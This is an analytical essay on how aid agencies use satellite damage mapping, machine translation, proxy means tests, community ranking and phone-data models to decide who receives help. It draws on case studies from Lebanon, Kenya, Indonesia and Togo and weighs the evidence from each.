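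For disasters in places with poor property records, agencies often start from a map of buildings instead. Machine-learning models can outline buildings across a whole country from overhead images, but they sometimes miss real buildings or outline ones that don't exist.

*Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), a study of hurricane damage in the United States, compared how people labeled building outlines when looking at satellite and drone images of the same places. Microsoft had generated the outlines by machine learning. People looking at satellite images labeled outlines as containing no visible building or debris about a third more often than those looking at drone images. Anyone checking the outlines from a desk would therefore have judged their accuracy differently depending on which images they had.

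The study could not measure the second kind of error because it started from the outlines. When annotators drew or altered an outline, the researchers discarded or corrected the change so that the two sets would match. That was sensible for comparing images, but in an aid operation it would keep an overlooked house off the map even after someone had noticed it.

Newer images and better models will find more of the overlooked houses, but they will not show that three families share one roof or that the family in a tent arrived last week. Residents could point this out if an agency walked through the area with them and a printed map before using the map to plan deliveries. They could also point out what a list of households leaves out. This matters whenever a formula is used to select aid recipients, because a family missing from the list is excluded before the calculation begins.

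### Labels that depend on the camera

A damage assessment model learns from images in which people have already graded the damage to buildings. If those grades are wrong, the model learns to repeat the mistakes, and testing it against other grades made the same way will not reveal them.

The Manzini study was mainly meant to check such grades. It covered 15,814 buildings hit by Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey, each photographed by a drone and a satellite within a few days. Eighty-three annotators from two high schools graded the satellite images on a scale from "no damage" to "destroyed", and reviewers then changed about a quarter of their labels. The drone grades came from an existing dataset that used the same scale.

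The satellite and drone grades disagreed for at least 29% of the buildings. Many buildings appeared in several satellite images, and this figure counts a building as a match if the grade from any one of them agreed with the drone grade. Using only the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone image, the disagreement was 32%. Careless grading is an unlikely explanation, since grades from two satellite images of the same building differed only 7% of the time.

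The satellite grades were also milder. Among buildings with major damage in the drone images, those given a lower grade from the satellite images outnumbered those given the same grade by more than two to one. The totals roughly agreed only for destroyed buildings. Drone images show details of two to five centimetres, compared with 30 to 80 for satellite images, but the drone grades could also be wrong, because water that has ruined the ground floor may not be visible from above at any resolution. Manzini and colleagues had no inspections from the ground, so they could not establish which grades were right. They also found no ground inspections in the 11 public datasets they reviewed.

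After Hurricane Laura struck Lake Charles, Louisiana, in 2020, officials used drone images instead of visiting houses to assess damage. According to a National Academies report that Manzini and colleagues cite, people misjudged the damage, which led to the demolition of houses that their owners could have repaired. The agencies involved then stopped doing virtual inspections.

An owner could have found that mistake in minutes by walking through the house, if someone had told them the grade before the demolition crew came. Residents could also help earlier by supplying photographs from inside a sample of buildings while the developers are still choosing their training data. But residents' word should not settle every case, because an owner may not recognise a cracked foundation and has a reason to exaggerate if a worse grade brings more money.

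Most of this is a problem for engineers to solve. They can test models against ground inspections and report a range of likely grades instead of a single one, as the study recommends. Agencies would first have to share their inspection records, which privacy rules often prevent.

### Languages the models handle badly

Machine translation is much worse for many of the languages spoken in crises. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and language models from three companies on sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages. The charity Translators without Borders had marked some of these languages as priorities based on the translation requests it received during the pandemic.

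The researchers scored each translation by how closely its words and letters matched those of a human translation. They called a system usable for a language if it passed a minimum on two such scores. Lingala and Khmer were the only priority languages with a usable system for translation from English. About half of the priority languages had one for translation into English. The best result for Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia, on one of the scores was 36 for translation from English and 61 for translation into English.

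An agency with these tools can therefore understand what people tell it better than it can answer them. It might collect complaints in dozens of languages but send warnings or instructions that few people can understand.

When the researchers asked for Kurmanji, one of the main forms of Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model produced Sorani, a different one. Any Kurmanji speaker would have noticed this within ten minutes of testing before launch. Other faults appear later. Google's score for translating Somali into English fell from 58 in 2023 to 37 in 2025, then recovered to 59 in 2026. An agency that had checked its Somali translations only in 2023 would have had no warning of the drop, so speakers need to check again after the provider changes its system.

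Software produced the scores, with only a small check by people, and a good translation can score badly if it uses different words from the reference. Most of the language models were small or older versions, so the results are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models translate.

Mistakes in language can also affect how urgently someone responds. Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, took 100 short emergency descriptions, translated them by machine into 29 languages and asked a model to rate how urgent each one was. One described a major gas leak in a residential area:

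| Language of the description | Rating by the model |
|---|---|
| English | Critical |
| Indonesian | Critical |
| Latin American Spanish | High |
| Chinese | Medium |
| Marathi | Low |
| Amharic | Not urgent |

If a hotline sorted its messages this way, an Amharic speaker would wait behind an English speaker reporting the same leak.

The experiment tested only one small model from the Llama 3.2 family, so it does not show that AI models in general behave like this. The model officially supports only eight languages, which do not include Amharic or Marathi. In 16 of the 30 languages, it failed to give a valid rating for more than a fifth of the descriptions. The emergencies were invented, and a small translation model may have weakened some of the wording before the Llama model received it. Ticona and Anastasopoulos report that human raters were consistent across four languages, but their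 breakdown of how ratings changed in translation does not clearly support this.

Stronger models did much better in a related test. In *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*, Nemkova, Adhikari and colleagues (2025) asked six models whether posts and news reports described a human rights violation or an attack on human rights defenders, changing only the language of the instructions. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini Flash 2.0, performed almost equally well in every language, and three of them held up well in Lingala and Burmese. The other two, the small open models Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, varied widely across languages and often reported violations that were not there.

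This is good evidence that unstable answers across languages are avoidable. It is weaker evidence about a hotline, because the posts and reports themselves were in Russian, Ukrainian or English, and a model that can follow instructions in Lingala may still misinterpret a frightened person's message in that language.

A better model would probably remove much of the problem without any participation, but the better models usually run on a company's servers. Small open models can run on a local machine without a connection, which Ticona and Anastasopoulos give as a reason for aid groups to prefer open models in disaster zones. The Red Cross volunteer Ivan Toga asked for AI that works offline and in local languages, but it is hard to get both in a small model. People who live with the power cuts are well placed to judge which matters more for a given task.

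Someone also has to decide which languages deserve the effort. Bansal and colleagues had to leave out Nuer, spoken in South Sudan and Ethiopia, because the data file was corrupted, and Congolese Swahili because no data was available. Engineers can repair a corrupted file, but Nuer speakers have the strongest interest in making sure that someone does.

### Tools that do not reach people

An AI tool can translate perfectly and still be unusable where people lack power, a stable connection or a working device. Ali, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible GenAI Use During Active Armed Conflict*, surveyed 89 volunteers in Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, a network of local aid groups. Of these, 39% disagreed that they could charge a phone or computer whenever they needed to use AI for their work, 38% reported lacking a stable enough connection, and 27% reported not having a working device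 available when they needed one.

The volunteers were recruited through personal contacts, so the figures do not represent the whole network or Sudan as a whole. The people they help may well be worse connected. Some volunteers could answer only because colleagues with internet access brought the survey to them in person. An agency that asked about connectivity through an online form would miss many of the worst-connected people and could conclude that an app was a good idea.

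A text chatbot is useless to someone who cannot read, and a form that requires an identity number excludes a family that lost its papers in the flood. By describing how they get information now, residents can identify most such obstacles before anyone writes software. Engineers can then add speech or offline access, and an agency can accept a neighbour's word in place of a document. It is harder to guess from an office that carrying a phone could be dangerous for some of the Sudanese volunteers, and no improvement to the app would change that.

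Other faults appear only when people use a service, as with the fingerprint scanners in Bidi Bidi. In a costlier failure of this kind, Louisiana sued homeowners over Road Home grant money. Many of them said the programme's representatives had told them they could spend it on repairs. In 2023 HUD announced relief for more than 3,000 homeowners with such debts, according to press coverage collected by HUD. If officials had asked a dozen early applicants to explain in their own words what the money was for, they might have discovered the misunderstanding before homeowners ended up in debt.

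## How do formulas choose who gets aid, and what can recipients find out?

Officials in Louisiana could look up what a house was worth and what the insurer had paid. Agencies that help refugees seldom have such records, because many refugees live on odd jobs, loans and money from relatives, which don't come with payslips. An agency could visit every home and add up what the family spends, but in a large population that would use up money meant for aid. Agencies usually use a proxy means test instead, which relies on easily recorded traits.

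### A proxy means test, step by step

The numbers in this example are invented. An agency has registered 50,000 refugee households and wants to give monthly cash to the poorest.

| Step | What the agency does | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Survey a sample | Interviewers visit 2,000 households and add up what each spends per person in a month | Whether need means low spending, debt, hunger or something else; whom to visit, and in which season |
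| 2. Fit a model | A statistician finds traits in the registration records that go with higher or lower spending and gives each a weight | Which traits the model may use, and how to treat missing answers |
| 3. Score every household | A computer applies the weights to all 50,000 records | How old a record may be, and who may correct it |
| 4. Set a cutoff | Households with predicted spending below $80 per person receive cash | Where the line falls, and which kind of mistake is worse |

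Suppose the finished model starts at $70 per person. It adds $25 if the head of the household finished secondary school and $20 if the household includes a man aged 18 to 50, and it subtracts $6 for each child.

| | Household A: two parents, two children | Household B: a grandmother, three children |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | $70 | $70 |
| Head finished secondary school | +$25 | $0 |
| Man aged 18 to 50 | +$20 | $0 |
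| Children | −$12 | −$18 |
| Predicted spending per person | $103 | $52 |
| Decision | No cash | Cash |
| Actual spending per person | $55 | $95 |

The father in household A has hurt his back and cannot work. His record correctly lists him as a 38-year-old man, but ability to work is not one of the traits the model uses. His family is poor enough to qualify but gets nothing, which is an exclusion error. Household B is an inclusion error because it gets aid it does not qualify for, since no record shows the money a son abroad sends.

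The calculation was correct. Household A was left out because someone chose which questions to ask at registration and set the line at $80. Raising the line to $105 would bring in household A along with many better-off families, and the agency would have to find more money or pay everyone less. Real models involve the same choices, but they use more traits and usually predict the logarithm of spending, so each trait changes the estimate by a percentage instead of a fixed sum.

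The exclusion error rate is the share of households truly below the line that are not selected. The inclusion error rate is the share of selected households that are truly above the line. An agency can estimate either rate only from households whose actual spending it has surveyed.

### Lebanon's formula for Syrian refugees

In 2016 WFP and UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, began using a formula of this kind to decide which Syrian families in Lebanon would receive cash. *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2018 version in detail. Three of the paper's seven authors worked for UNHCR in Lebanon.

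The team took the spending of 4,364 households from a survey and matched it to records UNHCR already held, such as ages, schooling, disabilities, former jobs in Syria and district of residence. Software set the weights with lasso, a method that drops traits that add little so that the model does not just fit the quirks of the sample. This is a simple kind of machine learning, since the result is a list of weights that a person could read. The cutoff was $87 per person per month, based on the Lebanese government's estimate of what a family needs to survive.

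The formula left out 26.7% of the households below the line, and 30.9% of the households it selected were above it. If 500 of 1,000 households were below the line, the formula would select about 530 households, including 366 of the poor ones, and miss the other 134. A lottery for the same 530 places would miss about 235. The formula performed about as well on another 521 households that interviewers visited after the team had finished the model.

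Visiting every family to ask about its home and belongings would have lowered each error rate by only about two percentage points. The team estimated that the visits would cost $5 million, enough to pay the monthly grant of $175 to more than 2,300 extra families for a year. The more accurate formula would have kept about the same number of families from being excluded.

Limited funding excluded more families than errors in the formula did. By the team's figures, about 110,000 families were below the eligibility line, but the two programmes that paid monthly cash for general needs reached about 56,000. Even a perfect formula would have left about half of the eligible families without that cash, although many of them received help with food.

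### What refugees in Lebanon knew and thought

The agencies did not share the formula with refugees or their own field staff, according to the *Community Based Targeting Report* from the CALP Network, an alliance of organisations that give aid as cash. When a family was rejected, field workers therefore knew no more about the reason than the family did. Even Altındağ and colleagues, writing for other economists, left out questions behind the model about specific medical conditions, children's daily activities and relationships within families, because the data were sensitive.

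Refugees gave sensible and fairly detailed answers when researchers asked them what makes a household vulnerable. *Community Consultation on Multi-Purpose Cash Assistance Targeting*, a study by the International Rescue Committee's research arm, Airbel Impact Lab, lists household size and composition, the type and condition of the shelter, debt, education, work skills, special needs and whether a woman heads the household. People in the CALP Network study added that the effect of household size depends on who is in the household. For example, a household of six with three earners is in a different position from two parents with four small children.

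Refugees in the Airbel study thought the selection was random. They could not see that the agencies' formula already used some of the criteria they proposed, such as the sex of the household head. They also described families with a steady income who received cash and families with no breadwinner who did not. Neighbours can be wrong about each other's income, but with error rates of 27% and 31%, there must have been many real cases of both.

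Shelter, one of the criteria refugees named, would have improved the formula. Altındağ and colleagues tested dozens of survey questions by adding them to the model one at a time. The most useful was the type of housing, especially whether a family lived in an apartment or a tent. Adding that answer to the existing records would have made the formula as accurate as one based on a full survey. Refugees also named about seven other criteria, so asking them would have produced a good list to test rather than a finished answer.

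Rodgers and Saghir later found the same frustration. In *Transparency and Accountability from the Bottom-Up* (2025), they report that people in 8 of 12 focus groups of Syrians and Lebanese thought selection was largely a matter of luck. Most programmes told applicants the result by text message and gave no reason for a refusal. A Lebanese man who had been asked about floor tiles and furniture in his own assessment guessed at the scoring from those questions: "If the house is fully furnished, then they don't feed you?" He was probably describing the government's programme for citizens, which uses a similar test.

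People who get no explanation from an agency look for one elsewhere. Rodgers and Saghir met three Syrians who had not applied for Lebanon's disability allowance because they had heard, wrongly, that their nationality barred them. *The hidden costs of opaque targeting* (de Soye and Saghir, 2026) describes how a team studying misinformation about cash aid concluded that the main cause was the opacity of the proxy means test. The team had expected to write mainly about rumours on social media.

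That conclusion is plausible, but the two publications supporting it are not independent evidence, because they draw on the same focus groups and Saghir co-wrote both. Focus groups can show that people are confused and angry about a formula, but not that the formula causes more misinformation than politics or the press does. Development Pathways, the consultancy that published the 2026 article, also designed Lebanon's disability allowance, which the article presents as a better model because it is open to people of every nationality.

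As Lebanon's economy collapsed, the share of refugee households counted as severely vulnerable rose from roughly half in 2018 to about 90% by 2022, according to an official evaluation cited by De Soye and Saghir. When nearly everyone is below the line, the formula has to rank very poor families against each other, and a difference of a few dollars in predicted spending can decide who gets aid. Refugees might find that ranking arbitrary even if they could see all of the formula's weights.

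A rejected family could appeal, but the scope was narrow. UNHCR and WFP's *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes for Targeted Assistance* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why a formula leaves out a poor household. In an implementation error, the household meets the criteria but its record is wrong, for instance because nobody has entered a new baby, and correcting the record solves the problem. In a design error, the record is right but the criteria miss the problem, as with the injured father in household A. Solving that takes either a new criterion or a home visit by someone with the authority to overrule the score.

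Lebanon's appeals system was meant to find new criteria by looking for patterns among the families who appealed. But the two agencies admit that it used those families' registration data without checking that the data were up to date, and made little use of what refugees said. The unit that advises both agencies on targeting knew of no joint operation anywhere that made home visits to reassess households the criteria had missed. It suggested that agencies try this, with field staff and community representatives choosing the households, because too many refugees would ask for a visit if they could.

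### Four categories in Kenya's camps

Until mid-2025, refugees in Kenya's Kakuma and Dadaab camps received the same food ration whatever their circumstances. As donations fell, the World Food Programme (WFP) cut that ration to 32% of a minimum food basket in June and July and stopped cash payments. In August it introduced "differentiated assistance", which sorted households into four categories. Development and Cooperation's *Ending up in the last category means no food at all* gives WFP's definitions of the categories and the share of Kakuma's households in each category. The ration figures come from WFP's reports.

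| Category | Whom it is meant for | Share of households in Kakuma | Ration, August 2025 | Ration, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Households headed by a child, an elderly person or someone with a disability, or with many dependants | 29% | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | Households with little income and many dependants | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | "Partially self-reliant" households in which someone works | 16% | None | 20% |
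| 4 | "Self-reliant" traders, business owners and people who had given up aid | 4% | None | None |

The remaining 11% of households had no category.

The data came from a government register of poor households. Kenya's labour and social protection ministry led the registration of 138,056 refugee households, starting in April 2024, with money and logistics from UN agencies, according to WFP's May country brief (WFP, 2025). WFP planned to use the register's social and economic details to set priorities.

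It is much less clear how those details determined a household's category. WFP's definitions leave out how much each trait counts and what happens when a household fits two descriptions. For example, Lucy Peter, a South Sudanese refugee, raises four children alone but runs a small shop, and she ended up in Category 4. Nothing in the definitions suggests machine learning or even a statistical formula like Lebanon's, and a plain checklist could produce the same four groups.

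Old or missing data probably put some households in the wrong group. Dominic Longolol's family was still in Category 4 after he lost his job as a Red Cross interpreter to budget cuts, and a register compiled in 2024 would not show a job lost in 2025. For *Examining the Link between Aid, Integration, and Support for Refugees*, MacDonald (2025) interviewed 18 refugee leaders in each of three rounds and heard of another possible cause. Many people in Category 3 had refused the earlier assessment because they feared it would force Kenyan citizenship on them under the Shirika Plan, a government scheme to turn the camps into ordinary settlements. If their missing answers made them look self-reliant, they lost food because of that fear. MacDonald's preliminary findings do not establish that link. By early October, WFP was checking the categories again, and more people were taking part.

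Ikanda and Owiso (2026), in *The ramifications of aid cuts on refugee lives*, also conclude that the agencies categorised households without enough background information. They recommend collecting more economic data and involving refugees in deciding who is most vulnerable.

### Who was consulted in Kenya, and when

WFP's *Kenya Annual Country Report 2025* says that WFP, UNHCR, the government's refugee department and "other partners" designed the system, and that the government led the rollout. Joljol Yahya, a master's student who has been a refugee in Kakuma for more than ten years, writes that the agencies consulted refugees only after making the main decisions. One of the works he cites for this was published in 2021, before the 2025 system existed, so his own experience is the better evidence. He says refugees first protested in the streets for equal rations, and then community leaders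 negotiated with the agencies and agreed to let the plan go ahead.

Other accounts fit his. Longolol told Development and Cooperation that "no one explained the criteria". Nation, a Kenyan newspaper, quoted a Ms Ateyo, who was still waiting for the refugee department to say when public participation forums would take place. But WFP describes an intensive communication campaign in August. Both sides may be right, since people can be told that there are four categories without being told why their own family is in the fourth. The refugee leaders MacDonald interviewed also complained that agencies often met them in expensive hotels, and that UNHCR staff arrived in vehicles and spoke only to leaders.

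Lack of time does not explain this. Ikanda and Owiso date the preparations to 2024, and the categories took effect in August 2025. CDAC Network also held a consultation about AI in Kakuma in 2024, although AI had far less effect than the categories on what people there ate.

### Cuts, protests and complaints

The apparent size of the cut depends on the month. In its August brief, WFP (2025) reported giving food to 512,887 refugees, or 69% of the camps' population, so about 230,000 people received none. Its annual report shows a drop of 11%, from 720,000 recipients to about 642,500. The figures differ mainly because new donations let WFP start paying cash to Category 3 in late September. MacDonald puts the payment at about $3.55 a month.

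On 28 July, shortly before the first distribution under the new system, demonstrations in the Kalobeyei settlement next to Kakuma turned violent. At the time, WFP linked the demonstrations to hunger and frustration over shrinking aid. In its annual report, it blamed the tensions around the August rollout on misinformation, political interference and uncertainty about rations, and said better communication had calmed the situation. Yahya writes that refugees burned down a food distribution centre. The researchers Bakewell, Bruni and Sterck report in the allAfrica article *Why It's a Bad Idea to Triage Refugee Food Aid* that police killed at least two people during protests.

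The protests then stopped, though people may not have accepted the categories. The leaders MacDonald interviewed attributed this to the heavy police presence at food distributions, and described the police reservists there as brutal and corrupt. Several also said that refugees no longer believed protest would change anything, though some felt relieved to know at last what they would receive.

Refugees could complain through a joint "recourse mechanism", and WFP counts more than 12,000 complaints. If no household complained more than once, that is about one in every eleven or twelve registered households. The count doesn't measure how many households were in the wrong category, because some complaints will have been mistaken and some people never manage to complain. Yahya, who was also affected by the new system, says he struggles to file a complaint because he has no income.

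UNHCR and WFP recommend answering appeals before reducing anyone's aid, as far as possible, so that wrongly classified families do not go hungry while they wait. WFP's timing in Kenya fell short of this advice. It handed out two months of food in August according to the new categories and planned an extra distribution in September for households that had since moved to a higher category, so those households had to wait weeks for the additional food.

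### Equal shares or more for the poorest

Bakewell, Bruni and Sterck found no refugee in any category who supported the new system. "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful," said Amina, a single mother of two. The researchers argue that almost everyone in Kakuma is poor and that families with a little more usually share it, so giving food to someone who could manage without it wastes little. Wrongly cutting off a family can lead to deaths. Even refugees with jobs earned about $50 a month on average, according to allAfrica's *Cut to the Bone*, and most supported many dependants.

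Dividing the August rations equally would have given everyone in Kakuma about 20% of a food basket, based on each category's share of households and ignoring differences in family size. Category 2 would have received the same as it did, and Categories 3 and 4 would have received 20% instead of nothing. But Category 1, which includes the child-headed households and many of the disabled people, would have dropped from 40% to 20%. WFP argues that targeting let it raise rations for the people most in need, and this is true for Category 1.

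Whether unequal rations do more good than equal ones depends on how different the households are and whether people share. If Category 1 is much worse off than Category 3 and the agency can tell them apart, the extra food does more good in Category 1. If the differences are small or the data are poor, equal shares are safer. In October MacDonald heard that many people in Categories 1 and 2 were giving food and cash to neighbours with less. Where that happens, the categories mainly determine who has to ask whom for food. Bakewell, Bruni and Sterck found that such help was declining, partly because sharing reveals the giver's category.

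### Would people cheat if they knew the formula?

Agencies usually defend secrecy by saying that people would lie to qualify if they knew the formula. The best evidence for this comes from Colombia, where officials scored households on a poverty index called SISBEN. Families below a threshold qualified for benefits such as subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover, in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), found that scores were at first spread smoothly across the threshold. After the national government gave the formula to municipal officials in the late 1990s, scores began to cluster just below it. The clustering was greater where mayoral elections were close.

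This is strong evidence of cheating, but it implicates local officials at least as much as poor families. Hiding the formula from the public would not have prevented the cheating, though hiding it from the people who enter the data might have. That is a reason for Lebanon's agencies to have withheld the weights from field staff, even if it left the staff unable to explain the formula's results.

Households' own responses to these formulas seem milder. In Indonesia, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2018) worked with the government to add questions about flat-screen televisions to a poverty census in randomly chosen provinces. In a survey six months later, households there reported owning fewer televisions than households elsewhere, but the gap later disappeared and television sales did not change. Some people evidently hid a television, but there was no sign that they went without one to look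 poor.

In Kenya, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight tested a machine-learning rule that classified people by how they used their phones (*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2020). Participants earned money if the rule put them in a particular group, and the researchers told some of them how it worked. People who knew the rule changed their phone use to suit it, which made an ordinary model less accurate. A model that gave less weight to habits that are easy to fake did better once the rule was public. The participants were not seeking aid, and phone use is much easier to change than the number of children in a household. Still, the experiment suggests that a designer who expects to publish a formula can build it to withstand some gaming.

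UNHCR and WFP have themselves tried different degrees of openness. UNHCR and WFP's *Technical Brief on UNHCR-WFP Joint Appeals Processes* (2024), a companion document with country examples, describes four operations. In Rwanda and Niger the agencies explained the criteria in full. In Uganda and Mauritania they gave only a summary, citing fraud and the complexity of their weighted indexes. Appeals came from households that the agencies had not put in the most vulnerable category:

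| | Criteria made public | Share of these households that appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of these households that moved to a higher category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | In full | 16% in six months | 71% | 11% |
| Uganda | In summary | 23% in four months | No figure | No figure |
| Mauritania | In summary | 41% in three weeks | 60% | 25% |

There are no comparable figures for Niger, where committees of residents applied the criteria themselves.

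Rwanda's lower appeal rate fits the agencies' view that people who can check themselves against clear criteria have less reason to appeal. A comparison of three countries with different rules and populations cannot prove this, and some of Rwanda's appeals were probably due to mistakes in the distribution lists. The agencies do list full openness as a strength of the Rwandan system. The success rates matter more for families, because in both countries with figures, most people who appealed won their appeals.

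Uganda received 27,039 appeals in four months and had recruited about 50 extra staff to handle them. The agencies expected each person to process four or five cases a day. At that rate, the work would have taken all 50 about 120 working days, even if they had done nothing else. An agency that saves money by using a formula has to set some of it aside to correct the formula's mistakes.

Applicants to Jordan's Takaful programme, which pays cash to poor Jordanian families with help from World Bank financing, knew only part of the formula that ranked them. Human Rights Watch reported in *Automated Neglect* (2023) that the algorithm used 57 indicators, including electricity use, water use and car ownership, but officials would not disclose the full list or the weights. Applicants could therefore guess that an old car had counted against them, but could not find out whether it had or by how much.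 Outsiders could criticise specific indicators only because they had learned what some of them were. Human Rights Watch questioned the use of electricity consumption, for example, since a poor family in a badly insulated house may use more than a richer one.

Keeping a formula secret makes more sense when it uses traits that families can hide or change. A family can move a refrigerator to a neighbour's house before an interview, but it cannot change which province of Syria it fled. Lebanon's formula relied on records that UNHCR already held, and Altındağ and colleagues count less misreporting as an advantage of that approach. Using existing records also weakens the argument for secrecy. If the formula were published, some families might still give false answers when they next updated their records, so the agencies would have to keep checking a sample.

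An agency can also explain a refusal without publishing any weights. It could send each rejected household the facts on its record and ask what is wrong or missing. The father in household A would then see that the record didn't mention his back, though he would still need someone who was allowed to take it into account.

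## Do communities choose recipients better than a formula?

Community-based targeting lets residents rank or select the households to be helped, so it can use what neighbours know about each other. The neighbours of household A, for example, would probably know that the father had hurt his back. Whether residents choose better than a formula depends on what counts as need. In a large Indonesian experiment, a formula was slightly better at finding households that spent little, but residents' rankings were much closer to local ideas of poverty and led to fewer complaints.

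### The experiment in Indonesia

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, worked with the Indonesian government in 640 neighbourhoods of about 54 households each. The government had good reason to look for a new method after 2008, when more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part in a national cash programme because people were so angry about its lists of recipients.

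The researchers randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one of three methods. The government fixed the number of recipients in advance, and each received a single payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage.

In the first group, government staff visited every home and recorded 49 traits for a proxy means test.

In the second group, residents met to rank every household in the neighbourhood. A facilitator hung a string from wall to wall, with one end for the poorest household and the other for the best-off. He held up cards naming two households, asked which was better off and hung the cards in that order. He then took the other cards one by one, in random order, and hung each where residents ranked it. This took about an hour and 40 minutes on average, and 45% of households attended. Nobody at the meeting knew how many households would be paid.

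The third method was a hybrid. Residents ranked households in the same way, but government staff then visited those ranked poorest and used the formula to choose among them.

A survey company had already asked a sample of households about their spending. The researchers counted a household as poor if it spent less than about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices.

| | Formula | Community ranking | Hybrid |
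|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly paid or wrongly left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households left out | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Complaints in the comment box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Neighbourhood heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Cost per neighbourhood, including residents' time | $153 | $110 | $213 |

The three-point gap in accuracy is small and statistically weak, and it comes mostly from households near the poverty line. Residents did about as well as the formula at finding the very poorest. In a simulation by Alatas and colleagues, a programme paying about $10 a month reduced the poverty rate from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with the community ranking. Every method missed more than half of the poor households, which is a much bigger problem than the gap between methods, although errors in the spending survey may exaggerate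 it.

The design put the formula at a disadvantage. A formula can compare families in different villages, but a community ranking shows only who is poorer within a village. If the formula had been used to select the poorest households across all villages, its lead would have grown to about six points. That matters to an agency dividing one budget among hundreds of villages.

Residents also got tired. Error rates were five to ten percentage points lower for the first household ranked than for those ranked in the second half of the meeting, so two shorter meetings might work better than a single long one.

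The hybrid has little to recommend it. It cost the most and was no more accurate than the community ranking, and ordinary residents were no happier with it than with the formula. They spent an afternoon or evening ranking their neighbours, but officials could then overrule the ranking.

### Satisfaction and elite capture

Community ranking made the payments easier to hand out. Facilitators had difficulty distributing the money in about 7% of neighbourhoods that used community ranking, compared with 14% of those that used the formula. In Central Java, where the researchers surveyed households again afterwards, 57% of people in formula neighbourhoods and 38% in community-ranking neighbourhoods thought that a poor household was missing from the list.

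This satisfaction may not have come from people having a say, and it is poor evidence that most residents had any influence. In half of the neighbourhoods that held ranking meetings, the neighbourhood head invited no more than seven people, typically local leaders such as teachers and religious figures. Residents there were just as satisfied as where everyone was invited. Alatas and colleagues suggest that people either preferred the resulting list or liked knowing that someone local had made it.

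The small meetings were mainly meant to test for elite capture, and the researchers found no sign of it. They were as accurate as the open meetings. Under community ranking, leaders and their relatives were about seven percentage points less likely to be paid than under the formula, whatever their income. This gap shrank when only leaders attended, but the leaders still did not favour their own families. Residents ranked ethnic minorities as slightly poorer than other households with the same spending, so minorities did not lose out either.

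This is reassuring about Indonesia, but $3 is a small temptation. A leader who would not cheat for a day's wage might do so for a year of monthly payments. As Alatas and colleagues acknowledge, people may also learn to manipulate a ranking once they have seen how it works.

*Targeting the poor* reports on a second, later Indonesian trial by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, across 600 villages. Community selection did less well at identifying the poor in this trial. The most promising method was self-targeting, in which people who think they qualify apply and officials then check them. It found poorer recipients than the proxy means test and cost less to administer.

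Both Indonesian experiments took place in settled communities, and displaced people may know much less about their neighbours. Altındağ, O'Connell and Achour (2024) note in *Geographic poverty targeting in social protection programs* that Syrian refugees in Lebanon's informal settlements have stronger support networks than those in separate dwellings. A ranking meeting would probably work better in a tented settlement than in a block of flats where families hardly meet.

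### Choosing by phone in Togo

When COVID-19 reached Togo in 2020, the government had no register of poor households to use in a formula, and it wanted to avoid gatherings. Its cash programme, Novissi, first paid informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from the voter register. The government then worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a team of researchers to reach the rural poor.

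Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe a method with two steps:

1. The team used wealth estimates that a machine-learning model had made from satellite images. It averaged them for each canton, Togo's smallest administrative area, and the programme was limited to the poorest 100 of 397.
2. The team surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers and trained a second model to predict their poverty from how they used their phones. The model drew on hundreds of measures, including where people made calls, how much they called at night and how they used mobile money. It then scored every subscriber in the country.

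The programme could afford to pay 29% of those who registered in the chosen cantons. Aiken and colleagues therefore tested how many of the poorest 29% of phone users in those cantons would have been missed by each method.

| Method | Poorest phone users left out |
|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% |
| Workers in the poorest occupation first | 59% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures, which are larger than cantons | 61% |
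| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% |
| People who spend least on calls and texts | 68% |
| A lottery | 70% |
| Informal workers first, as in the capital | 78% |

The phone model was the best option Togo had at the time, though it missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. The researchers did not compare it with community ranking. In a simulation of a nationwide programme, the phone model left out 50% of the poorest, while a proxy means test left out 37%. The 37% is a best case, because the team built and tested the proxy means test on the same survey, and Togo did not have the register needed to use it. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, a summary from a research network that runs randomised trials, notes that a proxy means test or community selection may do better when there is more time and data.

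Many people dropped out before the model could score them. Applicants needed a voter card and access to a phone, and in rural areas only 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, according to a survey from 2018 and 2019. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 28% of the subscribers who tried never succeeded. The 53% does not include the people lost at these stages. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but women without access to a phone could not apply.

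### What villagers thought of the data use

Recipients had almost no say in this method. The government set the aims and the researchers designed the model, so a villager's main choice was whether to register. The researchers got survey participants' consent before matching their answers to their phone records, but the model also scored millions of people who had not taken the survey.

In early 2023, Kahn, Pere and colleagues asked 32 people in three Togolese villages what information about themselves they would want to keep private (*Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, 2024). Fifteen had received money from Novissi. Earlier phone interviews had gone poorly, partly because some people thought phone records included what they had said on calls, so the team brought picture cards to explain to some of the villagers what the records contain.

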